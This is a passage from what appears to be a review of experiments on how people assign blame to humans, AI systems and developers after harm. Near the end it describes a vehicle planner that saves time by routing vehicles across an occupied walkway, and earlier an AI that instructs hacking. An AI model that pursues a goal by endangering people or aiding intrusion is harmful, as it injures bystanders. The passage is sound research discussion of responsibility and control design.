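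Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. People told exactly what to do got a blame rating of 87, compared with 47 for an AI in the same position. When the hacker chose the method, the ratings were 94 for a person and 74 for an AI. Participants evidently thought a person could have refused even detailed instructions.

Another version added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both cases. Adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user but had little effect on those for the AI. When Carro and Lagnado instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted, blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. Each experiment recruited different participants, so some of these differences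 may reflect who took part. But if the effect is real, listing more components could make a user seem less guilty even when her actions are the same.

Merely describing a system as more active has a less certain effect. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. One version said the chatbot "made an error" when it recommended a cure, while the other said the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The chatbot's average responsibility rating was 50 in the first version and 49 in the second. The average ratings were 72 and 69 for the company, and 43 and 42 for the patients.

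Petersen and Almor found that students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when the wording was active. This is weak evidence that a firm could shift blame by calling its software an agent, because the effect appeared only in this subgroup and the two stories differed in more than grammar.

### Conflicting results

In many of these results, people blame whoever was clearly at fault, human or machine, and blame the human more when both were at fault or nobody knows who was. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested the uncertain case with stories about mistakes in bank lending. In four studies, participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human.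 Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing the AI as less autonomous. One study supported that explanation, but they didn't preregister any of the four.

Other results don't fit so well. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to a machine instead of a human. Perhaps people treat handing over a task differently from working alongside a machine. Carro and Lagnado also cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system (Franklin et al., 2021; Mei et al., 2025).

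Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, told 300 people about a flawed legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, ratings of the human reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene in the versions where the AI did more, so the study can't show which difference changed the ratings. Its recruitment records are also incomplete.

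### What people ought to do

These ratings don't show who deserves blame. Liu and Li's participants may have been right to hold the reviewer less responsible when he could do little more than look for procedural errors. But they rated only the reviewer and the AI, not whoever had presumably limited his role.

The judgments of Awad and colleagues' participants are harder to defend. A human backup doesn't improve the car's software, and if either the software or the human could have prevented the death, both have a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. A manufacturer might deserve less blame if it could reasonably rely on the human to step in. That excuse is weak if the manufacturer knew that people stop watching a machine that usually works, a problem that contributed to the Tempe crash.

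*Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that users may be too quick to pass responsibility to an AI system by saying that "the system decided". The people who turned the dial to profit had little excuse for saying this, because false reports were the only way to earn more than 35 cents. The site manager who turns up the vehicles' speed has a better excuse. Vehicles can save time legitimately, by taking better routes or waiting less at the loading bay, and she may not know that the planner will save time by sending them across the walkway.

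Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction. The speed setting could display how often vehicles crossed an occupied walkway in simulation and prompt the manager to confirm her choice.
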